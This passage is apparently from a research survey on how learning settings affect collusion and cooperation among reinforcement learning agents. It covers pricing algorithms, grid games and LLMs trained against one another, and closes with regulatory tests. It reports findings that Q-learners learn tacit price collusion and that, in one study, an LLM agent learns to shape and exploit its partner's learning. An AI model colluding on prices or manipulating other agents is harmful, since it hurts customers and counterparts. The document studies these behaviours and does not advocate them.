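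Timing mattered less for sellers with memory if they could see their rival's current price. Their profits stayed high and punishment patterns appeared even at q = 0. If they saw only the rival's average price since their own last change, profits at low q were barely above those from random pricing, and hardly any punishment appeared. These results come from only ten runs for each value of q, with δ = 0.95 and exploration that faded over time.

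Regulators can affect both when prices change and what information about them is available. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day, so that drivers can compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues note that most academic studies associate the rule with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at different times, and publishing them increased competition there. The comparison fits the simulations, but the two markets differ in other ways, and the Australian rule predates the wide use of pricing algorithms.

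### Which experiences an algorithm learns from

An ordinary Q-learner uses each experience once and then discards it. Many newer algorithms store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly, a method called experience replay. The designer then has to decide which stored experiences the algorithm replays.

In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, Han (2021) varied this choice in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The sellers were deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners that use neural networks. Each stored its last 2,000 experiences and learned from 128 of them at a time.

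When the sellers replayed experiences drawn at random, their final prices were mostly between 1.43 and 1.55. Prices rose only slightly, to just above 1.51, when they used the 128 newest experiences instead, and so remained below the price of about 1.78 that Han took as typical of ordinary Q-learners.

Under a third rule, each seller stored only the rounds in which it had earned no more than its rival, as a firm worried about falling behind might do. Prices settled at 1.79 within about 375,000 rounds. The widget example suggests why. Alice would keep the rounds in which both merchants charged $6 or both charged $5, and those in which Bob undercut her, but she would discard every round in which she earned $300 by undercutting Bob. In her remaining data, $5 would never earn more than $150.

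None of these pairs learned to punish. When Han forced one seller to change its price for a round, both returned to their usual prices immediately. The sellers' networks gave the same price whatever the rival had charged before.

The learning rate also affected prices under random replay. At 0.001 and 0.0001, final prices were between about 1.49 and 1.55. At 0.000001, both sellers charged 1.67, and their prices ended close to whatever price they had started with. At 0.0000001, they learned so slowly that they were still charging their starting price of 1.59. A regulator who knew only that a firm used random replay couldn't infer that its prices would be competitive.

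### Tables and neural networks compared

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary Q-learners with two kinds of deep learner. One was the deep Q-network, with random replay. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of its prices directly, in small steps. Pairs of identical sellers competed in three markets, with 20 runs for each combination. Their profit gains Δ were approximately:

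| Market | Q-learner with a table | Deep Q-network | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand, as in Calvano and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

These results suggest that more advanced algorithms collude less easily than simple ones, although the advantage of deep learning is much smaller when sellers have limited capacity. Deng and colleagues note that Calvano and colleagues had suggested more advanced algorithms might collude at least as easily.

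Deng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to replay. Consecutive rounds resemble each other, and a Q-learner that updates after every round can settle into a pattern with its rival. Random replay breaks up these sequences. Random replay can't be the whole explanation, because PPO learns from its recent play and usually charged even less than the deep Q-network. Han's newest-first sellers also charged much less than ordinary Q-learners.

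The deep learners trained for 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for the Q-learners, so they might have needed more time to reach high prices. But Han's sellers with random replay stayed near the competitive price even after a million rounds.

The profit gains are also hard to compare across markets. With identical products, two sellers choosing at random among the 15 available prices would have a Δ of about 0.6, more than any of the algorithms achieved. The final prices are more informative. In both markets with identical products, the Q-learners' prices clustered near the monopoly level, while the deep learners' prices were more spread out but mostly close to the competitive level.

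Even for Q-learners, the outcome depended on what they could observe. Sellers that remembered both prices from the last round kept prices above the competitive level, while those that remembered only their own last price ended up near it. But sellers that remembered more of their own past prices charged more, so withholding a rival's prices from an algorithm doesn't reliably make it compete.

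## Gathering, hunting and populations: the same setting with opposite effects

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the pricing markets, an agent cooperates by making a single move, such as charging the high price. In other games it also has to learn how to carry out that decision, and cooperating may be harder or easier to learn than fighting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two games to study this. Agents with larger neural networks fought more in one game and cooperated more in the other.

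### Gathering and Wolfpack

In each game, two deep Q-network agents learn separately on a grid, and each sees only the part of the grid near it. At every step an agent moves, turns, stands still or fires a beam. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. By default δ is 0.99 per step, and the exploration rate falls from 1 to 0.1 during training.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and every apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured defection by how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in the game.

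In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Here the measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves at a capture, so it is 0 if they always capture together and 1 if they always capture alone.

The researchers first varied the games themselves. After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired more where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer. Wolves hunted together more when joint captures earned a larger bonus or when captures counted as joint over a larger distance.

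To compare these games with the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers took peaceful agents from rich environments and aggressive ones from poor environments and had them play each other. They estimated T, R, P and S from the average scores. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent facing an aggressive rival does better by fighting back, because the two then take turns removing each other and each has some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

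Some versions of the two games therefore look the same when judged only by their four payoffs, but the learners behaved differently in them.

### Changing the learners

Leibo and colleagues then varied three settings of the agents:

| Setting increased | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor δ | Rises | Rises |
| Stored experience, from 100,000 steps to a million | Falls | Falls |
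| Size of the neural network | Rises | Falls |

They explain the last row by how difficult each behavior is. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to aim at a moving target to remove the rival. Aggression is therefore the harder skill, and a larger network makes it easier to learn. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the harder skill because joint hunting requires the two wolves to coordinate, while a wolf can chase the prey without regard to its partner.

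This explanation fits both results, but it rests on a comparison of two network sizes in two games, and the researchers inferred the difficulty of each behavior from the rules. Still, it suggests asking which behavior is too difficult for the current learner before predicting the effect of a more capable one in any new game.

The second row concerns the store of experience that the agents replay. Leibo and colleagues call this store a batch, but it differs from the batches in Geng and colleagues' experiments. A larger store contains more experience of the other agent's behavior. Leibo and colleagues argue that in Gathering this helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps an agent aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

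### When patience pays for aggression

The first row differs from most of the results so far. Patience made agents more aggressive in Gathering, but it helped cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and raised profits in the pricing duopoly.

Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that firing the beam pays only later, once the rival has gone. A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose two agents share a patch and each collects an apple every ten steps. If one of them attacks, it collects nothing for ten steps while it aims. It then has the patch to itself for 50 steps and collects twice as fast. Over the 60 steps, it gets ten apples instead of six. With discounting, the comparison depends on δ:

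| δ per step | Value of sharing | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In this example, attacking is the better choice if δ is above about 0.935. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, being alone brings no extra apples and attacking wastes ten steps. This matches an exception in the experiment, where even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

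Wolfpack is harder to explain this way, because patient wolves captured prey alone more often. Leibo and colleagues saw two kinds of joint hunting: the wolves met first and then chased the prey together, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. Both delay the capture in return for a larger reward, so patience should favor them. The researchers give a reason only for the Gathering result. In Wolfpack, a high δ may make learning itself harder, since each estimate then depends on rewards further in the future. That would hold back joint hunting more than hunting alone, because joint hunting is more difficult.

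### When patience pays for cooperation

Two studies from 2026 found the opposite effect of δ in large populations where agents have reputations. In both, agents sit on a square grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbors. Each agent keeps its own small Q-table.

*Emergence of cooperation* describes a grid of 10,000 agents. Two agents that both cooperate get 1 each, and two that both defect get 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + b, and the cooperator gets −b. Each agent knows how many of the five players in its neighborhood, itself included, cooperated in the last round. Its reputation, between 0 and 1, goes up by a fixed step when it cooperates and down by the same step when it defects.

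An agent whose neighbors have no reputation learns only from its own payoff. As their average reputation rises, the agent gives more weight to their average payoff and less to its own, until at an average reputation of 1 it learns only from theirs.

Cooperating costs an agent b on average and raises its neighbors' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. If r is the neighbors' average reputation, cooperation has the higher immediate reward when r(1 + b)/4 exceeds (1 − r)b, or

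r > 4b/(1 + 5b).

At b = 0.42, cooperation is immediately worthwhile only if an agent's neighbors have an average reputation above 0.54. Agents start at 0.5 on average, so a typical neighborhood starts below that threshold. But an agent that cooperates anyway raises its own reputation, which leads its neighbors to give more weight to other agents' payoffs and makes them more willing to cooperate. That benefit comes in later rounds, and an agent with a low δ gives it little weight.

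The researchers varied α and δ from 0.02 to 0.98 at this value of b, with an exploration rate of 0.01. Cooperation emerged only when α was low and δ was high. They think fast learners overwrite their past experience and settle on whatever gives the most reward in the short run, before reputations can build up.

The settings alone don't always predict the result. With b = 0.47 and a larger reputation step, some runs ended in complete defection and others at about 80% cooperation, depending on the random starting conditions. When enough cooperators survived close together, their reputations rose and the cluster grew, but defection took over the entire grid if the clusters shrank.

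In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each of 40,000 agents gets a reward that is 40% its payoff from four games and 60% its reputation, which runs from 0 to 100. In each game, an agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.6 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scale reputation so that, before weighting, a perfect score counts as much as the best possible payoff from the four games, 6.4. Each reputation point therefore adds 0.6 × 6.4/100 ≈ 0.038 to an agent's reward each round.

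In the simplest version, cooperating adds a point of reputation and defecting removes one, so an agent that cooperates has two more points than if it had defected. That difference is worth 0.077 in every round it lasts. If two of the agent's neighbors are cooperating, defecting would add 0.4 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.48 to its reward now. Cooperating is worth more if 0.077/(1 − δ) exceeds 0.48, which requires a δ above about 0.84. This is only a rough guide, because reputation stops rising at 100 and the agents' tables record only their own last action, so the agents can't track how their reputation affects their rewards.

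Li and colleagues varied the learning rate α and the discount factor δ from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the same general pattern, with more cooperation at low α and high δ. They also tried two rule changes. One made low-reputation agents explore more than high-reputation agents. The other gave larger reputation gains to low-reputation agents that cooperated, and larger losses to high-reputation agents that defected. With both changes, cooperation stayed high across the whole range. How much the learning rate and discount factor matter can therefore depend on how the environment rewards a good reputation.

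In both studies a cooperating agent gives something up now and gains later, as an attacker does in Gathering. A higher δ makes delayed rewards count for more, whether they come from a good reputation or from having removed a rival. To predict the effect of raising δ, a designer needs to know which behavior has the delayed reward. Even then, the prediction can fail if the agents struggle to learn that behavior, as Wolfpack shows.

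### 900 agents with one network

Training a separate network for each member of a large population takes a lot of computation, so designers often let all the agents share one. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) found that such a population loses its ability to cooperate if it explores too much during training.

The 900 agents occupy a 30 by 30 grid. The payoffs have the same form as in *Emergence of cooperation*, with b between 0.1 and 0.4, but the agents have no reputations. Each agent sees its own last action and those of its four neighbors. The agents share one deep Q-network for choosing actions and one store for their experiences.

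The agents explore by softmax choice rather than by acting at random with a fixed probability. They pick higher-rated actions more often, and a setting called the temperature controls how much more often. If one action's estimate is 0.1 higher than the other's, an agent picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 but only 52% of the time at a temperature of 1. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature steadily over 95,000 steps of training, then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. They measured exploration as the average temperature in the first half of training and averaged each result over 30 seeds.

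Cooperation fell smoothly as exploration or the temptation b increased. Agents that had explored more dropped below 55% cooperation at a smaller temptation. All the populations had the same low temperature at the end, so exploration must have changed what the network learned.

Weng and Lee repeated the experiment at b = 0.25 with different network sizes, stores of experience, discount factors, loss functions (which measure the network's errors) and optimizers (which correct them). Several of these changes affected the amount of cooperation when exploration was low, such as larger networks and larger stores, which increased it. But in every case cooperation fell as exploration increased. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave nearly the same curve. The paper's discussion also lists learning rates among the settings tested, but the appendix shows no results for them.

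Here, unlike in Gathering and Wolfpack, one setting has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so a designer couldn't restore cooperation by tuning the other settings.

#### Why shared learning might fail

According to Weng and Lee, the network has to learn from experiences that contradict each other. Four cooperating neighbors may belong to a stable cluster, or they may be defectors that happened to explore in the same round, and the agent sees the same thing in both cases. More exploration produces more of these contradictions. All 900 agents also share one network, so experiences from agents at different stages of training affect the same estimates.

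The network's estimates of the value of each action give some support to this account. As exploration increased, learning still settled on stable estimates, but the gap between those for cooperating and defecting shrank almost to zero.

But a shrinking gap can explain only part of the collapse, because an agent that rates both actions equally still cooperates half the time. For cooperation to fall well below 50%, the agent must rate defection higher in most situations. Weng and Lee report the average size of the gap but not its direction, so this measure can't show how much of the decline comes from indifference and how much from a preference for defecting.

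They also report a check in which the agents always took the action with the higher estimate. But they give its temperature as 1, which by their own formula makes the choices more random, so the check as described can't settle the matter.

#### What the comparison agents show

To test whether sharing a network caused the collapse, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the temptation these agents could withstand fell at first, then leveled off and partly recovered. Weng and Lee conclude that sharing one network among all the agents contributes to the collapse.

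The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee counted cooperation as lost below 55% for the shared network but only below 15% for the groups. Grouping made the agents less sensitive to exploration, but it also left them with little cooperation to lose. Part of the recovery may even come from agents becoming indifferent between cooperating and not cooperating. If heavy exploration shrinks the gaps between the grouped agents' estimates too, their choices move toward 50% cooperation, well above the 15% threshold.

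Exploration also hinders cooperation when two learners have separate tables instead of a shared network, because it raises the discount factor they need before cooperation dominates.

Another test gives better evidence about the mechanism. Weng and Lee kept the single network but let each agent see the current temperature and how far training had progressed. With both numbers, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased and even rose slightly. Either number alone helped only over part of the range, and adding only the temperature lowered cooperation at high exploration. An agent that knows the stage of training can respond differently to four cooperating neighbors early and late, so this result supports the idea that contradictory experiences cause the problem. It also shows that a shared network can sustain cooperation after heavy exploration when agents see both numbers.

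The pattern of contacts also matters. In a small-world network, where a few long-range links join distant parts of the population, cooperation stayed low even with little exploration. Random connections gave almost the same results as the grid, as long as every agent still had four neighbors.

### Too little exploration and too much

However, exploring less is not always safer. Agents that start out defecting need some exploration to discover anything better, as Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019).

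In every round, each of their agents sees the last action of all the others, picks a partner and plays one prisoner's dilemma with it. The partner can't refuse. Each agent has one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing. Their exploration rates are 0.1 and 0.05 respectively, and δ is 0.99.

When the researchers paired agents at random, everyone learned to defect. When agents chose their partners, cooperation developed in stages:

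- **At first** the agents chose partners badly and learned to defect.
- **From about 2,500 episodes** they had learned to find cooperators, mostly to exploit them. The few cooperators got more games, though, because others kept choosing them.
- **From about 5,000 episodes** more agents learned to defect against partners that had defected and to cooperate with those that had cooperated. Exploitation became less profitable.
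- **After about 15,000 episodes** most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

Tit-for-tat works differently here than between two fixed players. A tit-for-tat agent copies what its current partner did in that partner's last game, even if that game was with someone else. An agent that punishes a defector therefore looks like a defector in the next round and attracts fewer partners. In some stages, agents that always cooperated earned more than those playing tit-for-tat, even though they depended on the tit-for-tat agents to keep defectors in check.

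Exploration drives the population from one stage to the next. With a lower exploration rate, the agents never reached widespread cooperation, even when Anastassacos and colleagues doubled the length of training. With a higher rate, they passed through the stages faster but cooperated less at the end.

Exploration helps early on, when most agents defect and a random choice may reveal that cooperation pays. Later it does harm, because most random departures from what agents have learned are then defections. Starting with high exploration and reducing it over time does not always prevent this. Weng and Lee's agents followed such a schedule and still lost cooperation when the early exploration was heavy.

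The effect also depends on who explores. Li and colleagues made agents explore more when their reputation was below their neighbors' average and less when it was above. With a baseline exploration rate of 2% and the strongest version of this rule, an agent 50 points below the average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above explores 0.3% of the time. The rule increased cooperation because agents with a bad reputation had more chances to repair it and those with a good one rarely damaged it by accident. Reversing the rule reduced cooperation. Both effects remained when reputation no longer counted toward the reward.

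Raising the baseline rate for everyone increased cooperation slightly at very low rates, reduced it sharply at intermediate ones, and brought it back toward 50% as the rate approached 1. The last rise isn't learned cooperation, because agents that always choose at random cooperate half the time.

### Language models trained together

There is still little evidence about language models, because the experiments that train them against one another have mostly varied parts of the training method rather than the learning rate, discount factor or amount of exploration.

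Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to maximize their own scores in three games. The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions. In the second, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In the third, they exchange messages before dividing coins. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to greedy play in every game and every model family, even where the models had cooperated at first.

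The researchers then used a method that adds a term to each update. The term takes account of how an agent's actions affect the other player's rewards. They also let the agent play some games against earlier versions of itself, and they reduced noise by comparing games that began from the same random draws. Removing one part at a time from the training of a small Qwen model gave these average scores:

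| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Dividing coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Weight of the added term set to zero | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Two greedy players score 1, 82.5 and 27.5 in the three games, so setting the weight of the added term to zero led to greedy or nearly greedy play in all of them. The method's other two parts each made a large difference in only one game. Testing on the prisoner's dilemma alone would have made both seem unnecessary.

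These averages come from three seeds for each variation. Even with the full method, two of eight seeds ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues also applied the settings they had used for Qwen to a model from another family, Olmo, in the coin game. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

The timing of updates can matter as much as their content. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small Gemma models in games of 20 rounds. When both models updated after every game, they ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and each earned 1 per round. In the stag hunt, 90% of runs reached the worse of the two equilibria, and the average reward was 1.30.

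One model then updated only after five games, to maximize its total reward over all five, while its partner still updated after each game. The slower model also saw a running count of past outcomes. These changes let it learn how its behavior affected what its partner learned. In the prisoner's dilemma, it used this to exploit its partner, earning 3.96 per round while the partner earned 0.10. In the stag hunt, the same changes led both models to the better equilibrium, where each earned 3.96.

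A longer view favored aggression in one game, as in Gathering, and cooperation in another, as in the populations with reputations. The extra information alone did not produce this effect when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one model a summary of the current game without changing when it updated.

They also had the partner in the prisoner's dilemma start out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The slower model ended up earning between 3.95 and 3.99 in all three cases, though it took longer to exploit partners that began less cooperatively.

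## When each firm chooses its own settings

In most pricing experiments so far, both sellers had the same settings. Competing firms would each choose their own, and a firm might earn more with different settings from its rival's. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice of settings as a game between two designers. When each designer pursued only its own profit, prices ended up just above the competitive level.

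### The designers' game

Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Each charges a whole number from 0 to 6, and the cheaper one serves every customer. The number of units sold is 6 minus the lower price. A single owner would charge 3 and earn 9 a round, so two sellers sharing the market at that price earn 4.5 each. If both charge 1, they earn 2.5 each. At any higher shared price, either could earn more by undercutting the other, so 1 is the natural competitive benchmark.

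The sellers are Q-learners that remember only their rival's last price. Each designer picks a learning rate α between 0.01 and 1, an exploration rate ε between 0 and 0.5, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Each setting has ten evenly spaced values, and the chosen values stay fixed. Each designer therefore has 1,000 options, which makes a million possible pairs. Carissimo and colleagues ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds, which took a week of parallel computing.

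A designer's payoff is its seller's average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including those in which the algorithm is still learning. Early and late rounds count equally, so δ affects only how the algorithm learns, and choosing a low δ doesn't necessarily mean the designer is impatient.

A designer's best response is the option that earns it the most against the other designer's choice. Suppose Alice and Bob, the widget merchants, can each choose a low or a high exploration rate. These invented figures are their monthly profits, with Alice's first:

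| | Bob: low rate | Bob: high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: low rate | $10,000, $10,000 | $6,000, $12,000 |
| Alice: high rate | $12,000, $6,000 | $7,000, $7,000 |

The high rate is Alice's best response to either of Bob's choices, and the same is true for Bob, so both choose it and each earns $7,000 instead of $10,000. The choice of settings is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for the designers, whatever game their algorithms are playing.

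Among the million pairs, Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and δ = 0.22. These settings were also the best response to most of a rival's options.

Prices at this equilibrium are noisy, with at least one seller charging something other than its preferred price in about 42% of rounds. Rewards two rounds away count for less than 5% of their value, so the threat of a long price war hardly affects what the algorithms learn. Profits are slightly above the competitive level. Two sellers that always preferred a price of 1 would earn only 2.36 each with this much exploration, so these sellers must prefer higher prices some of the time.

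The equilibrium assumes that each designer knows all three of its rival's settings. Carissimo and colleagues also calculated best responses for designers that know only some of the settings and treat every value of the rest as equally likely. The results changed considerably. When designers knew and chose only ε and δ, the equilibrium exploration rate was about 0.05. When they knew and chose only α and ε, the exploration rate was 0.15 and the learning rate was 0.33. Real firms rarely know a competitor's settings, so even designers that compete as hard as they can may not end up near the single equilibrium.

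### Unequal settings and who profits

Carissimo and colleagues also looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of pairs where no other pair would give one designer more without giving the other less. Every pair they found on it was unequal. One seller learned fast, explored often and had a high δ, while the other learned slowly, explored little, had a low δ and earned more.

A heavy explorer can raise joint profits partly because its random prices are often high, which lets its rival charge more than 1 and still make the sale. Under the game's rules, the best fixed price against a seller that chooses every price at random is 2, which earns 5.14 a round on average, more than half of the monopoly profit. The random seller earns 1.29, so together they earn 6.43, compared with 5 when both charge 1.

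The explorer earns about half of what it would at the competitive price. The pairs on the frontier are less extreme, because ε is at most 0.5 and the explorer also learns. Still, a firm would have little reason to accept this role unless its rival compensated it or the same owner controlled both sellers.

Other studies disagree about which seller gains from unequal settings. Deng and colleagues found that the faster of two Q-learners usually undercut the slower one and earned more. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, the seller whose exploration faded more slowly earned more in the long run, but a long-run measure leaves out most of the profit lost while exploring. Carissimo and colleagues used a measure that includes those losses when they found an advantage for the cautious seller.

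*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* adds that the effect of exploring more than a rival depends on whether the rival explores at all. In it, Ivan Conjeaud simulated pairs of memoryless Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma. When both explored, the one that explored more learned sooner that defecting earns more, and it profited while its rival was still cooperating. But a learner that never explored did better than a rival that did, because both came to prefer defection and the explorer still sometimes cooperated by accident.

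### Exploration that fades, and profits after training

Sellers in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues explored widely at first and then gradually stopped. Carissimo and colleagues argue that no designer competing for profit would choose this schedule. If every round counts, a seller loses money while it chooses at random, and a rival can take advantage of that. Once the seller has stopped exploring, it can no longer adapt. Carissimo and colleagues also found that the best responses to extreme settings were more moderate, whereas fading exploration goes from one extreme to the other.

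However, the designers could choose only constant exploration rates, so the experiment shows which constant rate does best against another constant rate, but not how either compares with a rate that fades. A seller could explore for the first 1,000 rounds and then avoid the cost of random prices for the remaining 39,000. The researchers did not test whether this would beat a constant rate of 0.278, which depends on how much the seller's rival keeps changing.

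In an appendix, they recalculated the designers' payoffs from what the algorithms had learned by the end. The equilibrium moved to ε = 0.44 and δ = 0.99. Exploration no longer lowers the designer's payoff, so heavy exploration becomes attractive. The appendix lists the learning rate as unchanged at 0.22, but it is 0.12 in the main result, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

This calculation only approximates profits after training. Carissimo and colleagues fixed each seller's final pricing rule and worked out what it would earn in response to the prices from the learning period. They didn't let the two final rules play against each other, which could have led to a different mix of prices. The appendix also doesn't report how high prices would be at the new equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether designers that care only about profits after training would compete prices down to a low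 level.

The researchers consider this way of counting profits itself a sign of coordination, because it makes sense only if the algorithms train together and their designers ignore the profits earned during training. But a firm could train its algorithm against a copy in its own simulator, without losing sales or contacting its rival.

### Do high prices imply an agreement?

In most countries, it is illegal for firms to agree to keep prices high, but generally legal for them to keep prices high by reacting to each other without an agreement. Economists call the first explicit collusion and the second tacit collusion, and they have usually described collusion by algorithms that learn to charge high prices as tacit. Carissimo and colleagues argue instead that strongly collusive prices require settings that designers would not choose independently, so the designers must have coordinated them.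 They call this algorithm orchestration and consider it explicit collusion.

#### Independent choices can also lead to high prices

The first step of this argument fails in some games. Conjeaud let two designers each choose only an exploration rate to maximize long-run average profit. He proved that both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium.

The proof relies on designers being able to turn exploration off. If only one seller explores, both algorithms end up ranking the competitive price highest. The explorer's random prices cost it money, so its designer would do better to turn exploration off. If neither seller explores, their long-run profits never fall below the competitive level, and some starting estimates lock them into a higher price, so their expected profit is above the competitive level. A designer that turned exploration on would lose this advantage. At any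 other candidate equilibrium, a designer earning no more than the competitive profit could gain by switching to zero exploration.

Conjeaud also simulated a market with 15 prices and found a second equilibrium, in which both sellers explored too much to maximize their joint profit. Competition between the designers reduced collusion there but didn't eliminate it.

Two sellers that never explore might also get stuck at high prices in Carissimo and colleagues' own game. Each seller's starting estimates are calculated as if its rival chose at random, so two identical sellers would begin by charging 2. If tied sellers split the customers equally and both start from the same state, the update rule eventually moves them to 3, where they stay and share the full monopoly profit. That equal pair would belong on the frontier, but the researchers report only unequal pairs. Their handling of ties may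 explain this. In one passage, tied sellers split demand equally, but in another, customers choose a seller at random, which could give the two sellers different experiences and break the pattern.

Designers can also reach high prices by choosing among algorithms that have already been trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) had each firm choose a type of pretrained pricing rule and a learning rate for using it in the market. When the firms had equal costs, profits rose about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level in one equilibrium and about 50% in another. After repeating the analysis with more learning rates, the researchers concluded that firms did not need to coordinate their learning rates to collude. Collusion did not last when one firm had lower costs. All the rules had been trained in pairs with identical settings, but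 a single firm could have done that training alone.

*Learned Collusion* examines a different setting, a bias toward cooperating that each firm can give its Q-learner. It similarly concludes that firms adjusting this bias in response to their own profits can arrive at stable biases that favor collusion, without even a tacit agreement.

Whether independent designers would avoid collusive settings depends on what they can choose and when they count profits. Carissimo and colleagues have good evidence that they would avoid the most collusive pairs when settings are constant and profits are counted during learning. Their evidence doesn't cover firms that train in a simulator first, or the fading exploration used in the best-known collusive results.

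#### Other reasons for choosing the same settings

Even if both firms could earn more by changing their settings, they may have arrived at those settings without an agreement, for example by using the same supplier. Carissimo and colleagues point out that internet platforms increasingly provide pricing algorithms to their sellers, and that such a platform may prefer to raise everyone's profits together. This case fits their idea of orchestration best, because one company chooses both firms' settings. According to *Beyond Human Intervention*, the US Federal Trade Commission argued in a 2024 brief that existing law covers both shared pretrained algorithms and agreements on settings.

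It is harder to say whether the sellers themselves have colluded. Under the definition in *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026), an outcome is collusion only if both parties' choices contributed to it and each had a reasonable alternative that wasn't collusive. A seller that rents software without knowing how it works has made a choice, but that choice may not show any intention to collude.

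Firms might also install the same software independently and never change its default settings. If the default were the low exploration rate from the invented table, Alice and Bob would each earn $10,000 without communicating. Their settings wouldn't need to match exactly. In Calvano and colleagues' market, profits stayed high even when one seller learned twice as fast as the other.

Imitation could then keep them there. If Alice copies whichever merchant earns more, she has no reason to change her settings while she and Bob both earn $10,000. Unequal settings are less likely to last, because the lower earner would copy the higher earner. Equal settings are therefore weaker evidence of an agreement than the frontier results suggest.

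A firm that tested other settings would eventually discover the $12,000 option, but at one price change an hour, a single trial of 40,000 rounds would last more than four and a half years. Until then, the firm could be using settings that aren't a best response simply because it hasn't found better ones.

Evidence about how a firm chose its settings would reveal more about its intentions. Records might show that the firm rejected a setting it knew was more profitable to avoid upsetting its rival, or that the two firms discussed their choices. Carissimo and colleagues propose that firms under investigation should have to show that they tuned their algorithms for their own profit. This requirement would help identify agreements, but the results of Conjeaud and of Luo and colleagues suggest that a firm could meet it honestly and still charge high prices.

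#### How far the game applies

Carissimo and colleagues say that Q-learners in a two-seller market are unlikely in practice, and that their study's greatest limitation is that we don't know which algorithms companies use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Other algorithms may not offer designers the same choices. The ones that Frick studied adjust their own exploration and have no discount factor, so designers could not choose two of the three settings in the designers' game.

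The researchers hope their approach can help define which algorithms to prohibit, but they would have to repeat the analysis for each kind of algorithm and market. The computer scientist Aaron Roth, who has studied high prices among algorithms that make no threats, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out."

### Testing for collusion from prices alone

A regulator usually sees a firm's prices but not its settings. Carissimo and colleagues therefore propose a test of whether two streams of prices could have come from their equilibrium:

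1. If neither stream is noisy, reject the equilibrium, because designers at the equilibrium choose to explore.
2. If the prices are noisy but the two streams differ, reject it, because the equilibrium settings are equal.
3. If the streams are noisy and alike, compare their average with the range of possible prices. Reject the equilibrium if the average is far above the bottom of the range.

They suggest simulating prices for comparison at the equilibrium, on the frontier and with fading exploration. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would then measure how far the real prices differ from each simulated set. This standard test finds the largest gap between two sets of data in the share of prices at or below any given level.

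Failing the test is poor evidence of collusion. Two shops that always charge the competitive price would fail at the first step, and the researchers list competitive pricing as one explanation for steady prices. Sellers at Conjeaud's equilibrium without exploration would also fail at this step, even though their designers chose their settings independently. Sellers whose prices differ because one has lower costs or better products would fail at the second step.

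The third step is the most relevant to customers, but it requires the regulator to know the competitive price. A regulator who knew it could compare it with actual prices without the first two steps. Carissimo and colleagues also don't specify how much variation counts as noise or how close to the bottom an average must be, and they report no error rates.

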